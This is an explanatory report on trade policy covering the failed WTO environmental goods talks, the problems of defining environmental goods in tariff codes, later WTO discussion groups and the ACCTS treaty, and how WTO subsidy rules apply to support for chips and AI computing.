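At a WTO committee meeting in June 2017, 11 of the 18 participants spoke about the stalled talks, and most called for them to resume or said they were ready. Raja reports in *EGA participants call for stalled talks to resume* that the United States did not speak on the subject. China said a deal should reflect "common but differential responsibility", the principle in climate talks that rich countries should do more. This was close to the special treatment it had sought in 2016.

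In 2021, Republican and Democratic groups in Congress separately urged the Biden administration to restart the talks, but the administration promised only to consult and assess the idea. CSIS proposed a new list of about 30 products that directly cut emissions. It suggested accepting an 80% threshold and China's snapback but giving developing countries no exemptions. The list left out bicycles, lithium-ion batteries and solar panel components to avoid known disputes, though CSIS acknowledged that a deal without solar panels would face questions about its credibility.

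The participants have never formally abandoned the negotiations, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Environmental Goods Agreement (under negotiation)* still has the old status in its title. In practice, governments have moved to other methods. The EU now aims to ease trade in environmental goods through its bilateral trade agreements, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the impact of EU's agreements on key environmental aspects* (2025). At the WTO, a discussion group with 79 members covers environmental goods among other subjects, and in March 2026 it published a package of mainly analytical work, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Participants launch MC14 environmental sustainability package, chart new phase of action* (2026).

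According to a newsletter from SUFE, a university in Shanghai, one member told the group that its research had informed a decision to conditionally cut tariffs on 33 goods used to make offshore wind equipment. A government can make such a cut on its own. A revived agreement open to all would still need China, the EU and the United States to reach critical mass, and the United States has been raising tariffs.

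## How to define an environmental good when products have several uses

A revived agreement would also need a product list, but governments have never agreed on what makes a product environmental. Negotiators held 18 rounds of talks from 2014 to 2016 without settling on a definition, so they had no shared test for resolving disputes such as the one over bicycles.

### Lists in place of a definition

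The Harmonized System has no chapter for environmental goods, so negotiators who want to cut tariffs on them can't start from existing chapters, as they can for farm goods. Water filters, for example, are classed with machinery, and bamboo flooring with wood.

The best-known definition, from the OECD and the EU's statistical office in 1999, covers goods that measure, prevent, limit or correct environmental damage, as well as cleaner technologies and products. In an OECD paper, *Liberalising Trade in "Environmental Goods"*, Steenblik (2005) notes that this could in theory cover almost any good, from machines to biodegradable fabrics. Some developing countries still found it too narrow, because they expected to import but not export the manufactured goods that others had proposed.

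Governments therefore wrote lists. In a Doha Round paper circulated by the WTO, New Zealand called this "defining by doing" and chose products by referring to the OECD's definition, APEC's work and existing trade agreements. Such lists can differ greatly. CSIS found that the OECD's list and APEC's 2012 list of 54 goods overlap by only 30%.

Governments can agree to list a product without agreeing on why it belongs there, but a list gives them no principle for rejecting a bad nomination. According to an APEC policy brief (2012), a good with several uses could qualify if at least one use promoted green growth. Many ordinary engine parts could pass that test.

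### One code for two power stations

Code 8411.82 covers gas turbines with a power above 5,000 kilowatts, whatever their fuel, except jet and propeller engines. Suppose two companies each import a $10 million turbine of 20,000 kilowatts into a country with a 5% tariff, one to burn methane from a landfill and the other to burn natural gas from a pipeline. Each pays $500,000 in duty. If the country abolishes the tariff on the whole code, the natural gas plant saves as much as the landfill plant. Helping the natural gas plant may benefit the climate if it replaces a coal-fired plant, but not if it replaces a wind farm.

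An ex-out could limit the tariff cut to some of these turbines. The APEC (2012) list of environmental goods records several descriptions for this code. Brunei specified turbines that generate electricity from landfill gas, so only the first turbine would qualify. Russia specified turbines of up to 50,000 kilowatts, so both would qualify. Australia mentioned turbines that burn natural gas as a possible ex-out, which would apparently favour the second.

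Countries share only the first six digits of tariff codes, so a government that applied Brunei's ex-out might create an eight-digit code for landfill turbines, while its neighbour defined them differently or kept a single code. This freedom can also help a government avoid a promised tariff cut. APEC's 5% cap covers certain large electrical machines used in wind turbines (code 8501.64), but CSIS found that China still charged 10% in 2019. China's own ex-out described the machines differently, so China considered them outside its APEC commitment.

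Ex-outs work well when the difference between products is easy to see. The APEC list separates solar water heaters from other non-electric heaters, and a customs officer can usually tell them apart. A landfill turbine may have modified burners, but an officer would probably need technical documents to confirm this. The importer has $500,000 at stake, and Steenblik warns that such distinctions can give traders a reason to bribe officials. In another Doha Round paper circulated by the WTO, the EU acknowledged that ex-outs could create extra work for customs and asked when they were necessary and feasible.

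### Other ways to sort the turbines

A government could instead base the tariff on how the buyer uses the turbine. The WTO's agreement on civil aircraft already does this for aircraft parts, and a manufacturer's part number can help show that a part qualifies. The landfill company would sign a declaration about its fuel, and inspectors could visit later. This is practical for a few large turbines that stay in one place.

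Checking how a product is used is much harder for pumps, which have thousands of buyers. One Doha Round list circulated by the WTO included sewage pumps and centrifugal pumps lined to prevent corrosion. A lined pump could work at a sewage plant or carry acid in a chemical factory, and inspectors might have to check importers' records and warehouses to find out which. Tax authorities dye low-tax diesel to catch people who misuse it, but there is no equally simple way to mark a pump for a particular use.

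India's *Procedural and Technical Aspects of the Environmental Project Approach* (2005) proposed cutting tariffs only for approved projects. The landfill company would apply to a national authority and list the turbine, pipes and other goods it needed, with quantities and customs codes, as well as any services, such as engineering. The authority would have a fixed time to decide whether the goods suited the project's environmental aim and have to explain any refusal. According to another Indian paper circulated by the WTO, a WTO committee would write the criteria and the national authorities would apply them.

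India argued that this would largely remove the problem of multiple uses, because each product would have a known purpose. That is probably true for the turbine, but its manufacturer would not know in advance which customers could import it duty-free, and applying would hardly be worthwhile for a single $2,000 pump. Steenblik points out that when governments waive tariffs for "priority" projects, exporters see the decisions as arbitrary and open to political influence. The government approving the projects would also lose the tariff revenue, so it would have a stake in its own decision, much as a coastal state does when it decides whether to recognise its own fish stock as overfished.

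Other members also objected that governments could already cut tariffs for projects on their own. India replied in a paper circulated by the WTO that its plan would set common limits and criteria. These would help exporters only if they were precise enough for a WTO panel to enforce.

A government could also favour turbines from factories with low emissions. Customs officers cannot tell from a finished turbine how much its factory emitted, so they would have to rely on certificates, as they do for organic food. Many WTO members also oppose different tariffs for otherwise identical goods, because WTO rules require equal treatment of "like" products. Even a turbine from a clean factory can burn natural gas for decades. This approach makes more sense for goods such as steel, which do most of their environmental damage during production.

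| Method | Landfill turbine | Natural-gas turbine | What officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole customs code | Duty-free | Duty-free | Type and power of the turbine |
| Ex-out for landfill gas | Duty-free | 5% | Technical design |
| End use | Duty-free | 5% | The fuel, after installation |
| Project approval | Duty-free if approved | Depends on the criteria | The project plan |
| Production method | Depends on the factory | Depends on the factory | The manufacturer's certificate |

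For most products with low tariffs, covering the whole tariff code seems best. A 5% duty on a $2,000 pump is only $100, and checking how the pump is used could easily cost more. Checking use makes sense for expensive goods with high tariffs, or where cheaper imports could do real environmental harm.

### How much of the trade is environmental

Nobody has accurately measured how much of the trade in a whole list of environmental goods is for environmental use, because trade statistics record what a product is, not what it is for. For example, pipes used in solar water heating share a code with pipes that carry oil and gas (APEC, 2012). APEC's own list includes ex-outs, which cover only some of the products under a six-digit code. APEC (2021) acknowledges that these make the list's trade figures less exact, because countries share data only at the six-digit level.

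Steenblik cites a mid-1990s estimate that only 10% of centrifuges were sold for environmental purposes. If trade in centrifuges were worth $1 billion, the usual method would count all of it as environmental, although only $100 million would be. The nearly $1 trillion figure governments used during the 2014–2016 talks is therefore probably too high. Vossenaar, in *Identifying Products with Climate and Development Benefits for an Environmental Goods Agreement*, looked at more detailed national codes for the 54 APEC categories, but these could give only "some insight" into the environmental share.

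The most detailed public assessments of the draft lists counted products, not the value of trade. In 2015, the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment examined a leaked list of about 650 products and found that about 140 could bring environmental gains. About 120 had no environmental justification, including aircraft engines, products containing asbestos, and bamboo chopsticks. In November 2016, the group assessed a shorter list of 304 products and found that about 5% would do meaningful good, according to Inside Trade's *NGO says only five percent of items on leaked EGA list*. CSIS, apparently describing the same assessment, reports that most of the products were neutral and about 11% were harmful.

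These are one campaign group's judgments. It also objected to parts for nuclear fuel, which a government that wants more low-carbon electricity might welcome. But even if the true number of clearly beneficial products was three times the group's 2016 count, it would have been only about 15% of the total.

Negotiators could have listed a product only if a minimum share of its use was environmental. In an earlier WTO deal on medicines, negotiators tended to include an ingredient if more than half of the amount consumed went into finished medicines. Centrifuges would have failed a similar test for environmental goods, though governments would have needed reliable figures on use to apply it.

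### Whose products get on the list

Transport & Environment also complained that governments often nominated goods their own industries already exported successfully, such as Japan's electric cars and China's solar equipment. Negotiators invited industry representatives to discuss the list, but not independent experts. CSIS similarly says the APEC list reflects the interests of developed countries, which export most of the heavy machinery on it.

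One reply is that developing countries export listed goods too. An UNCTAD study cited by Steenblik found that, as a group, they were net exporters of several, including fluorescent lamps, ethanol and thermometers. But this reply partly relies on broad product codes, since most thermometers have little to do with the environment. The WTO Secretariat's study of Japan's proposed list found that most developing countries were net importers of the goods on it.

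A better reply is that a solar panel cuts emissions whoever profits from it, and lower prices help buyers in poorer countries. Governments also put more effort into tariff talks when their exporters stand to gain. The complaint is more convincing about the products the lists leave out, because a useful product with no large exporter behind it may never be nominated.

Transport & Environment proposed an independent board that would assess each product over its whole life cycle and publish its reasons. The board could have removed chopsticks from the list of environmental goods, but the EU could still have refused to accept duty-free bicycles.

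### Keeping a list up to date

UNCTAD's *Environmental Goods & Services* cites an OECD estimate that half of the environmental goods that would be in use in 10 to 15 years did not yet exist. By August 2023, the APEC list was more than ten years old, and the Australian APEC Study Centre had helped identify 21 goods and technologies that members could add. Efficient appliances become outdated especially fast. A refrigerator that uses less electricity than competing models today may be less efficient than average in five years.

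Removing an old product from a list is difficult once governments have bound its tariff at zero. New Zealand proposed a "living list" that members would update. But if each addition needs consensus, updates can be slow, as they were under the 1996 Information Technology Agreement. Steenblik suggests that a list could refer to an outside technical standard and change automatically with it. Customs officers would then have to track every revision.

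The World Customs Organization revises the Harmonized System about every five years. *Code Shift* (Steenblik, 2020) reports that the 2022 edition created new codes for several solar technologies. Solar panels now have their own code, so negotiators no longer need an ex-out to separate them from LEDs.

The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on 1 January 2028, after six years of technical discussions. The World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) lists 428 new six-digit codes and 172 deletions. New codes distinguish hazardous plastic waste, plastic waste that needs the importing country's consent, and other plastic waste, in line with the Basel Convention, a treaty on waste shipments. Some proposals for new plastics codes came from a WTO discussion group.

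New codes help most when products differ physically. They would not separate two identical turbines that burn different fuels. Small industries may also have to wait for their own six-digit codes, because in 2005 a product normally needed at least $50 million in yearly world trade to get one, with some exceptions for environmental reasons.

### The same problem with AI chips

Customs codes do not separate chips for training advanced AI from other processors. Code 8473.30, for example, covers computer parts ranging from a circuit board with a powerful AI chip to an empty case for an office PC. The performance limits in the US chip tariff of January 2026 therefore work like an ex-out, which picks out only some of the products within a code.

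US Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) sets limits for two bands of chips. The lower band covers chips with a "total processing performance" between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The performance score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it falls within the band.

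A customs officer can check these figures against the manufacturer's specifications, which is easier than predicting what fuel a turbine will burn. But the figures measure what a chip can do, and the same H200 could train an AI model, run a chatbot or simulate the weather. The tariff's exemptions therefore depend on use. The data-centre exemption, for example, covers only sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The customs guidance lists these exemptions but does not specify how importers must prove the use.

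The performance limits are based on US export-control rules, according to White & Case, and those rules have needed frequent revision. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had slower connections but similar processing performance. A year later, the United States dropped the connection test and restricted the A800. It changed the rules again in January 2026 to allow case-by-case review of some export licences (Pillsbury, 2026).

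The United States could make these changes without other governments' consent. An international rule that relied on customs codes would have to wait for a new edition of the Harmonized System, and the next one after 2028 is unlikely before about 2033.

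## WTO environmental initiatives since 2016

After the environmental goods talks collapsed, the fisheries talks were the only WTO negotiations on binding environmental rules to continue, and members opened no new ones. Governments that wanted the WTO to do more turned to discussion groups, which any member can join and whose conclusions aren't binding. These groups don't require governments to give up tariffs or need the consent of members that stay out.

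Members set up two groups in November 2020, one on trade and environmental sustainability and one on plastics pollution. A third group, on fossil fuel subsidies, followed in December 2021 with a statement from 45 members, according to Health Policy Watch.

### The three groups

| Group | Members in March 2026 | What it brought to the Yaoundé conference |
|---|---|---|
| Structured discussions on trade and environmental sustainability | 79 | A ministerial statement, a report and papers from four working groups |
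| Dialogue on plastics pollution | 83 | A ministerial statement and five technical papers |
| Fossil fuel subsidy reform initiative | 48 | A ministerial statement, guidelines on crisis subsidies and sample questions |

These figures come from SUFE's *Plastics Dialogue coordinators issue MC14 ministerial statement, technical outcome package* (2026). If they include the EU as 28 members, as WTO tallies usually do, the fossil fuel group has only 21 separate governments.

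The structured discussions took up the subject of the failed tariff talks, but members do not negotiate in them. One working group covers environmental goods and services, and the others cover climate measures that affect trade, the circular economy (reuse and recycling) and subsidies. In October 2025, members discussed how to reuse more electronics and which goods and services help sustainable farming, according to SUFE's *TESSD* (2025). In March 2026, after five years of discussions, members said they were ready to choose priorities and take concrete action.

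The plastics dialogue has the broadest coverage. Its participants account for almost 90% of world trade in plastics, about the share that governments required for the 1996 Information Technology Agreement. China is one of its six coordinators. PINA's *Ministerial statement at MC13 outlines concrete action to tackle plastics pollution* (2024) reports that the group listed actions participants "could take" at the 2024 ministerial conference. One was to make trade in products such as single-use plastics easier to track. According to the WTO, each action came with examples of policies some members already had.

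The group has since moved slowly. Fortnam (2025) reported in *WTO plastics group eyes voluntary guidelines by MC14, final outcomes by MC15* that the group hoped to have voluntary guidelines ready for Yaoundé and "concrete, pragmatic, and effective outcomes" for the following conference, expected in 2028. The five papers it took to Yaoundé cover how to monitor trade in plastics, design trade measures, regulate single-use products, manage waste and expand the use of substitutes. Governments can use the papers to draft laws but are not obliged to follow them.

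New Zealand coordinates the fossil fuel group, which includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Chile and Colombia. The group wants to phase out harmful subsidies for coal, oil and gas. GTR's *WTO advances fossil fuel subsidy reform plans* reports that in 2024 the group planned to make such subsidies more transparent, roll back government support introduced during the 2022 energy crisis, and identify the most damaging subsidies. The group's March 2026 guidelines advise governments to keep crisis support transparent, targeted and temporary.

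The group's guidelines may be less useful than its sample questions for Trade Policy Reviews, in which WTO members periodically question each government about its trade policies. Every member undergoes these reviews, so the group's participants can ask about fuel subsidies in countries that have never joined it. A review can embarrass a government but can't require it to change a subsidy.

### Yaoundé and after

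A fourth group, the Coalition of Trade Ministers on Climate, works at a higher political level. Ministers formed it in 2023, and it now has 63 members, led by Ecuador, the EU, Kenya and New Zealand. The ministers met in Yaoundé on 28 March 2026 and adopted a "menu of voluntary actions", which Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) sets out.

The menu includes regular talks between trade, climate and finance ministers, and discussion of national climate measures in WTO committees. It also includes technical help for the poorest countries and small islands, work on how to measure the emissions embodied in traded goods, and cooperation in areas such as renewable energy, green hydrogen and farming. None of the items has a target or a deadline.

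James (2026), in *Environment, climate, and sustainable development at MC14*, found that more than two-thirds of the official ministerial statements at Yaoundé mentioned sustainability. Yet the conference ended without a general declaration, as Junio (2026) reports in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, and the main environmental result from the full membership was a decision to keep negotiating on fisheries.

Since then, governments have mostly set up more discussions. At Yaoundé, twelve members, including Australia, Brazil and Canada, founded a dialogue on farm trade and sustainability, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Agriculture's *Statement establishing a Dialogue on Emerging Agricultural Trade Issues* (2026). Brazil and Australia have also created a forum on trade and climate change. In June, members launched an initiative to share information about climate measures that affect trade, according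 to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Launch New Trade and Climate Transparency Initiative* (2026).

### Four countries write their own agreement

Six governments negotiated binding rules outside the WTO. New Zealand, Costa Rica, Fiji, Iceland and Norway announced talks in September 2019, and Switzerland joined in January 2020, according to MFAT's *Timeline and history of ACCTS*. On 15 November 2024, four of the six (Switzerland, New Zealand, Iceland and Costa Rica) signed the resulting treaty, the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS).

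All four signatories had taken part in the failed environmental goods talks, where the draft list of August 2016 had 304 tariff lines. They agreed to abolish tariffs on 360 goods, including solar panels, efficient motors, smart meters and water treatment equipment. They also opened up trade in 114 services and wrote 13 voluntary guidelines for environmental labels, according to SECO's *ACCTS*, a summary by the Swiss economics ministry.

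The blog post *Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS)* (2024) notes that the agreement contains a general definition of environmental goods as well as the list. The definition has not settled which goods belong on the list. La Ruta del Clima, a Costa Rican campaign group, told legislators that the definition was broad enough to admit products with no environmental benefit. The Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's committee report on the agreement, *Dictamen afirmativo de mayoría* (2025), records the objection.

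By contrast, the main Swiss business federation, economiesuisse, objects in its submission *Vernehmlassung Abkommen über Klimawandel, Handel und Nachhaltigkeit* (2026) that the list covers only a fraction of the products that help cut emissions and waste. It wants to add chemicals and pharmaceuticals, which are among Switzerland's largest exports. The four governments can agree to add goods through a joint commission.

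The federation estimates Swiss exports of the listed goods at 6 billion to 21 billion francs a year. The range is probably wide because many of the goods share customs codes with other products.

The four countries could agree on a long list partly because they had little to lose. Switzerland had already abolished its industrial tariffs in January 2024, and Costa Rica kept farm products off the list. None of them had to open a large protected market, as China would have had to in 2016, or expose an industry like the EU's bicycle makers to more competition.

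Free riding was also less of a concern. An agreement on 360 goods covers too little trade to qualify as a free-trade agreement under WTO law, so the most-favoured-nation rule should oblige the four to extend their tariff cuts to every WTO member. The four accepted this without waiting for a critical mass, which was easier for them than for a large importer.

### Rules on fossil fuel subsidies

The agreement goes beyond the 2016 talks by limiting fossil fuel subsidies. It bans the most harmful kinds, including certain subsidies for producing coal, oil and gas. It also caps new support and freezes existing support. The rules cover tax breaks as well as direct payments.

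A tax refund is exempt from the restrictions if the user still pays enough for the carbon in the fuel. For Switzerland, the threshold is 50 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose the tax on diesel is 80 centimes a litre and a bus company gets 60 centimes back. A litre of diesel releases about 2.65 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the remaining 20 centimes come to about 75 francs per tonne and the refund is allowed. If the company got back 70 centimes, it would pay only about 38 francs per tonne and the restrictions would apply.

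According to economiesuisse, this threshold protects a Swiss refund of about 85 million francs a year to licensed transport companies. Switzerland can continue support that fails the test at its present level but may not expand it. New fossil fuel support above about 1.1 million francs a year is generally forbidden.

There are many exceptions. Governments may pay for emergency fuel stocks, help people in a crisis, and temporarily support power supplies while they expand renewable energy. The Swiss government also considers refunds of its carbon levy exempt if companies promise to cut their emissions in return. These refunds came to 155 million francs in 2023.

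Costa Rica obtained an exception for the fuel subsidies it gives its fishers, so the four countries allowed a type of subsidy that the second-phase fisheries draft would restrict. Costa Rica's fisheries institute at first opposed the agreement because it left out fish farming and some kinds of fishing. Six weeks later it reversed its position, citing the exception among its reasons.

If one party to ACCTS thinks another has broken the rules, it can take the dispute to arbitration, so the WTO's empty Appellate Body is no obstacle. But a party that dislikes its obligations can withdraw with six months' notice, under MFAT's *ACCTS Chapter 8 Final Provisions*.

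### Waiting for a third ratification

The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. New Zealand ratified it on 1 July 2025, according to MFAT's *ACCTS text and resources*, and Iceland had done so by March 2026. MFAT's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026), which the four trade ministers issued at Yaoundé, mentioned no third ratification.

The lower house of the Swiss Parliament approved the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability on 18 September 2025 (Swiss Parliament, *Abkommen über Klimawandel, Handel und Nachhaltigkeit*, 2025). A committee of the upper house then asked for a public consultation, which the government had skipped. The Swiss farmers' union had complained that skipping it bypassed an important check (SBV, *Abkommen über Klimawandel, Handel und Nachhaltigkeit*, 2026). On 9 September 2026, the government reported broad support for ratification (Ziegler,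 *Suisse*, 2026).

Costa Rica's legislative committee recommended approval of the agreement in November 2025. The agreement enters into force on the first day of the third month after the third government gives notice, so if that notice came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 March 2027.

Any WTO member may then ask to join, but every existing party has to approve the terms of its entry. Governments that took part in the negotiations, such as Norway and Fiji, may get a faster procedure. The four ministers agreed on principles for new members in June 2025 and renewed their invitation at Yaoundé.

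### Objections to work by groups

India and South Africa set out the main legal objection in a 2021 paper to the WTO's General Council. The paper addressed groups negotiating on subjects such as electronic commerce and investment, not the environmental groups in particular. They accepted that any members may meet to discuss any subject, but argued that a group needs the consent of the whole membership to add the rules it negotiates to WTO law.

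This argument does not prevent the environmental groups from holding talks, but it would matter if they tried to turn their guidelines into a WTO agreement. IISD reports that by the end of the Yaoundé conference, India was the only member still opposing the addition of the investment agreement, which has 129 participants. An environmental agreement among 79 or 83 members could face the same opposition.

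India's procedural objection is reasonable, since the WTO's founding treaty requires consensus for new plurilateral agreements. It is a weaker reason to stop groups of members from working together, because members that stay out take on no duties.

Countries that stay outside a WTO environmental initiative may still feel its effects. Ducros and Kelly (2026), in *Rebuilding trade rules through WTO reform*, note that low-income countries fear environmental provisions could serve as non-tariff barriers. If most large importers adopted the same rules for plastic packaging, for example, an exporter in a country outside the group would have to follow them or lose customers. The Schweizerischer Gewerbeverband, the Swiss small-business association, raises a similar concern in its *Vernehmlassungsantwort* (2026), which warns that voluntary environmental labels often become a practical condition for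 selling in a market.

### Preparation or substitute

Supporters of small groups of countries say they can develop trade rules that others can adopt later. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that new kinds of trade rules tend to come from such groups, whose experiments can guide larger efforts. The four signatories likewise call their agreement a "pathfinder".

Voluntary initiatives have sometimes fed into formal trade negotiations and rules. APEC's voluntary list gave governments a starting point for the environmental goods talks, although those talks failed. More recently, a WTO discussion group contributed proposals for the new plastics codes in the 2028 customs classification. Customs officers will apply these codes even in countries that never took part in the discussions.

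The timing of the voluntary groups doesn't support the strongest version of the sceptical argument that voluntary work replaces binding rules by letting governments look active without giving anything up. The environmental goods talks had stopped almost four years before the first groups began, and members adopted the 2022 Agreement on fisheries while the groups were meeting. But the groups have not started any binding negotiations, and the plastics group has postponed its "concrete" results until 2028.

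There is little evidence that the groups have changed national policy. The clearest example is still one member's tariff cut on goods for offshore wind equipment, which the member linked to the structured discussions. The plastics group's 2024 statement drew on policies that governments already had. At Yaoundé, the fossil fuel group mainly produced questions and guidelines, and announced no agreed cuts in subsidies.

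The four-country agreement has required little change so far. The Swiss government says Switzerland already meets all the agreement's obligations and needs no new laws. Costa Rica can keep its current fuel subsidies, and its legislature's lawyers described the agreement's value as mainly symbolic. New Zealand and Iceland have ratified the agreement, but its obligations don't apply until it enters into force.

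However, the agreement does limit future subsidies, which worries Swiss businesses. Economiesuisse wants assurances that plants producing both heat and power won't pay higher levies, and the small-business association has promised to fight any extension of the agreement that restricts energy subsidies further. A later Swiss government that wanted to introduce a large new fuel subsidy would need parliament's approval and would also have to find an exception, face possible arbitration or leave the agreement after giving six months' notice.

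## WTO subsidy rules and state support for semiconductors and AI computing

No international agreement limits subsidies for chips or AI computing the way the 2022 Agreement limits fishing subsidies. A government that objects to another country's support for chipmakers or data centres has to rely on the general rules in the SCM Agreement. Those rules work best against subsidies that require the recipient to buy domestic goods, but much government support for AI has no such condition.

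### What a complaining government has to prove

The SCM Agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. It allows other specific subsidies, but members can challenge them if they cause harm. USTR notes that a third category, which protected some subsidies from challenge, has expired.

Suppose a government gives a company $1 billion to build a memory-chip factory. If the company must export half its chips or buy domestically made machines, WTO rules prohibit the grant, and a complaining government only has to prove that the condition exists. The condition can be unwritten if the facts show that the grant depends on it. But the government may require the company to build the factory at home.

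If a grant carries no banned condition, the complaining government has to prove that the grant caused harm. If memory chips fell from $10 to $7 after the factory opened, the government would have to separate the effect of the grant from other causes, such as weak demand for phones or better production methods.

| | Banned subsidy | Other specific subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| What the complaining government must prove | The subsidy depends on exports or on using domestic goods | The subsidy harms its industry or trade |
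| Consultations before it can request a panel | 30 days | 60 days |
| Panel's deadline | 90 days | 120 days |
| What the losing government must do | Withdraw the subsidy | Withdraw the subsidy or remove the harm |
| Retaliation if it does not comply | "Appropriate" | In proportion to the harm |

A country that wins a WTO case normally gets no compensation for past losses. If its chipmakers lost $500 million in sales while the case was running, they would not get that money back.

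A government can also act alone by imposing a countervailing duty on subsidised imports that injure its own industry. American industries have obtained such duties on computer chips, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. The process can be fairly quick, as in a recent solar case. The United States imposed preliminary duties of 126% on Indian solar imports in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *US, China Challenge Modi's 'Make in India' Factory Incentives*, 2026). In September, it set final subsidy rates of up to 173.70% for producers in India, Indonesia and Laos (Hsiao, *US finalizes anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on solar imports*, 2026). A US trade commission then found that the imports had injured American manufacturers, which cleared the way for final duties (DiGangi, *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers*, 2026).

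But a countervailing duty protects only the home market. It would not help an American chipmaker that lost customers in Brazil to a subsidised rival, and it doesn't cover online AI services.

### Grants and tax credits for chip factories

According to Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion. About $39 billion of this was for factories. The law also created a tax credit with no overall limit. In 2025, Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of the investment for factories whose construction begins by the end of 2026. A company that spends $20 billion on an eligible factory saves $7 billion in tax.

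The credit could cost more than the grants. Kim reports that companies announced nearly $450 billion in private investment after the law passed. If half of that qualified at the 35% rate, the credit would cost about $79 billion.

| Programme | Form of support | Size | Main difficulty for a complaining government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grants | Cash for factories | $39 billion | Proving harm |
| US tax credit | 35% of investment | No overall limit | Proving harm |
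| US stake in Intel | 9.9% of the shares | $8.9 billion | Proving that Intel got a good deal |
| China's third national chip fund | Investment in companies | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Finding a private price for comparison |
| EU Chips Act | Mostly aid from member states | €43 billion, including private money | Proving harm |

The EU adopted its Chips Act in September 2023, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid in the shadow of the Chips Act*. Much of the public money comes from national governments, whose aid the European Commission must approve. In November 2025, the Commission approved €450 million of Czech aid for a factory owned by the American chipmaker Onsemi, according to Global Trade Alert's *Czechia* (2025). The United States would have little reason to challenge aid to one of its own companies.

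Kim argues that the CHIPS Act breaks WTO rules against discrimination and that the United States would have to defend it under the security exception. But the GATT expressly allows governments to limit subsidies to domestic producers, so the argument is weaker for a factory grant than for a tax credit that rewards buyers of American goods. A country challenging the grants would probably have to prove harm.

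China has complained about the grants without filing a WTO case against them. Its representative told the WTO's subsidies committee in May 2023 that the grants showed a "Cold War mentality", according to The Star's *Tech war* (2023). In January 2025, China's commerce ministry announced an inquiry into whether US subsidies had harmed Chinese makers of older types of chip, according to Ahmad's *China Investigates U.S. Semiconductor Subsidies Over Market Harm* (2025). Such an inquiry can lead to Chinese duties on American chips without a WTO ruling.

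The United States would face a different obstacle if it complained that subsidised Chinese chips had displaced Nvidia's in China. Article 6.7 of the SCM Agreement rules out a claim of displaced sales if the complaining country restricts its exports of the product, as the United States does with advanced AI chips. It could still argue that subsidised Chinese chips were undercutting American prices in other markets.

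### Equity stakes and state-owned lenders

A grant has an obvious value, but a government's purchase of shares is a subsidy only if private investors would not normally have invested on the same terms. Suppose China's national fund pays $1 billion for 10% of a chipmaker, and private investors would have demanded 15% for the same money. At their valuation, the fund's 10% is worth only $667 million, so the company has received a benefit of $333 million. If the company isn't listed and most of its other investors are also state-owned, a complaining government may have no private price to compare with the fund's.

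In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel at $20.47 a share, on a day when the shares closed at $24.80. A few days earlier, the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to pay $23. The government therefore paid less than a private investor, which makes it hard to argue that the purchase itself subsidised Intel. Of the $8.9 billion total price, $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, so Intel had expected to receive that money without giving up shares.

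The stake may still help Intel if customers and lenders believe the government won't let the company fail. That kind of help may not count as a subsidy. In a dispute between the EU and Indonesia over stainless steel, a panel treated the SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions as closed, which excludes some ways governments influence companies, according to *WTO Ruling on Cross-Border Subsidies Sparks Trade Law Debate* (2026).

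The same dispute concerned Chinese money for steelmakers in Indonesia. The EU had treated this support as coming from Indonesia's government, and the panel ruled against the EU's duties in October 2025. According to Third World Network, both sides appealed, and the United States said the findings were wrong because a subsidy counts whichever government pays it. If other panels follow the ruling, a government may struggle to act against chips from a Malaysian factory that received cheap financing from a Chinese state bank.

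State banks raise a further problem even when they lend at home. A $5 billion loan at 2% interest saves a chipmaker $150 million a year if a commercial bank would charge 5%. But a government challenging the loan must also show that the lender is a "public body" or acted on government instructions. In 2011, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a state-owned company is a public body only if it exercises government authority. It accepted that several Chinese state-owned banks met this test.

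In the early 2000s, for example, the United States imposed a duty of about 44% on memory chips from Hynix, a South Korean company, after finding that the South Korean government had directed banks to rescue the company. A WTO panel ruled against the duty, but the Appellate Body overturned the panel's main findings in 2005.

### Cheap computing, power and land

The SCM Agreement covers goods, while AI developers mostly sell services. The WTO's services agreement calls for negotiations on subsidies, but members have not agreed on any subsidy rules in more than 30 years. A government must still treat foreign and domestic companies equally in sectors where it has promised to, so a grant reserved for domestic AI companies could violate the agreement in some countries.

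India, for example, pays up to 40% of the cost of renting AI chips for approved users. If a subsidised start-up sells a translation service online, the SCM Agreement offers a foreign competitor little help. The subsidy might count as support for a good if the start-up instead uses the chips to design a car part for export, but it would be a small share of the part's price.

Cheap electricity can be worth much more. A data centre that constantly draws 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour saves it about $26 million. A discount on government-supplied power is a benefit only if the price is below the market price in that country. Even then, the discount is normally exempt if all businesses can get it on neutral terms. The same tests apply to land. Roads and other general infrastructure are exempt, but a power line built for one data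 centre might not be.

A power discount that depends on using domestic chips would be much easier to challenge. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese AI chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. That condition favours domestic goods, so the discount appears to be illegal even though the data centres sell services. A complaining government would need evidence of the condition but would not have to prove lost sales. That evidence could be hard to get because China's subsidy reports have often left out local programmes.

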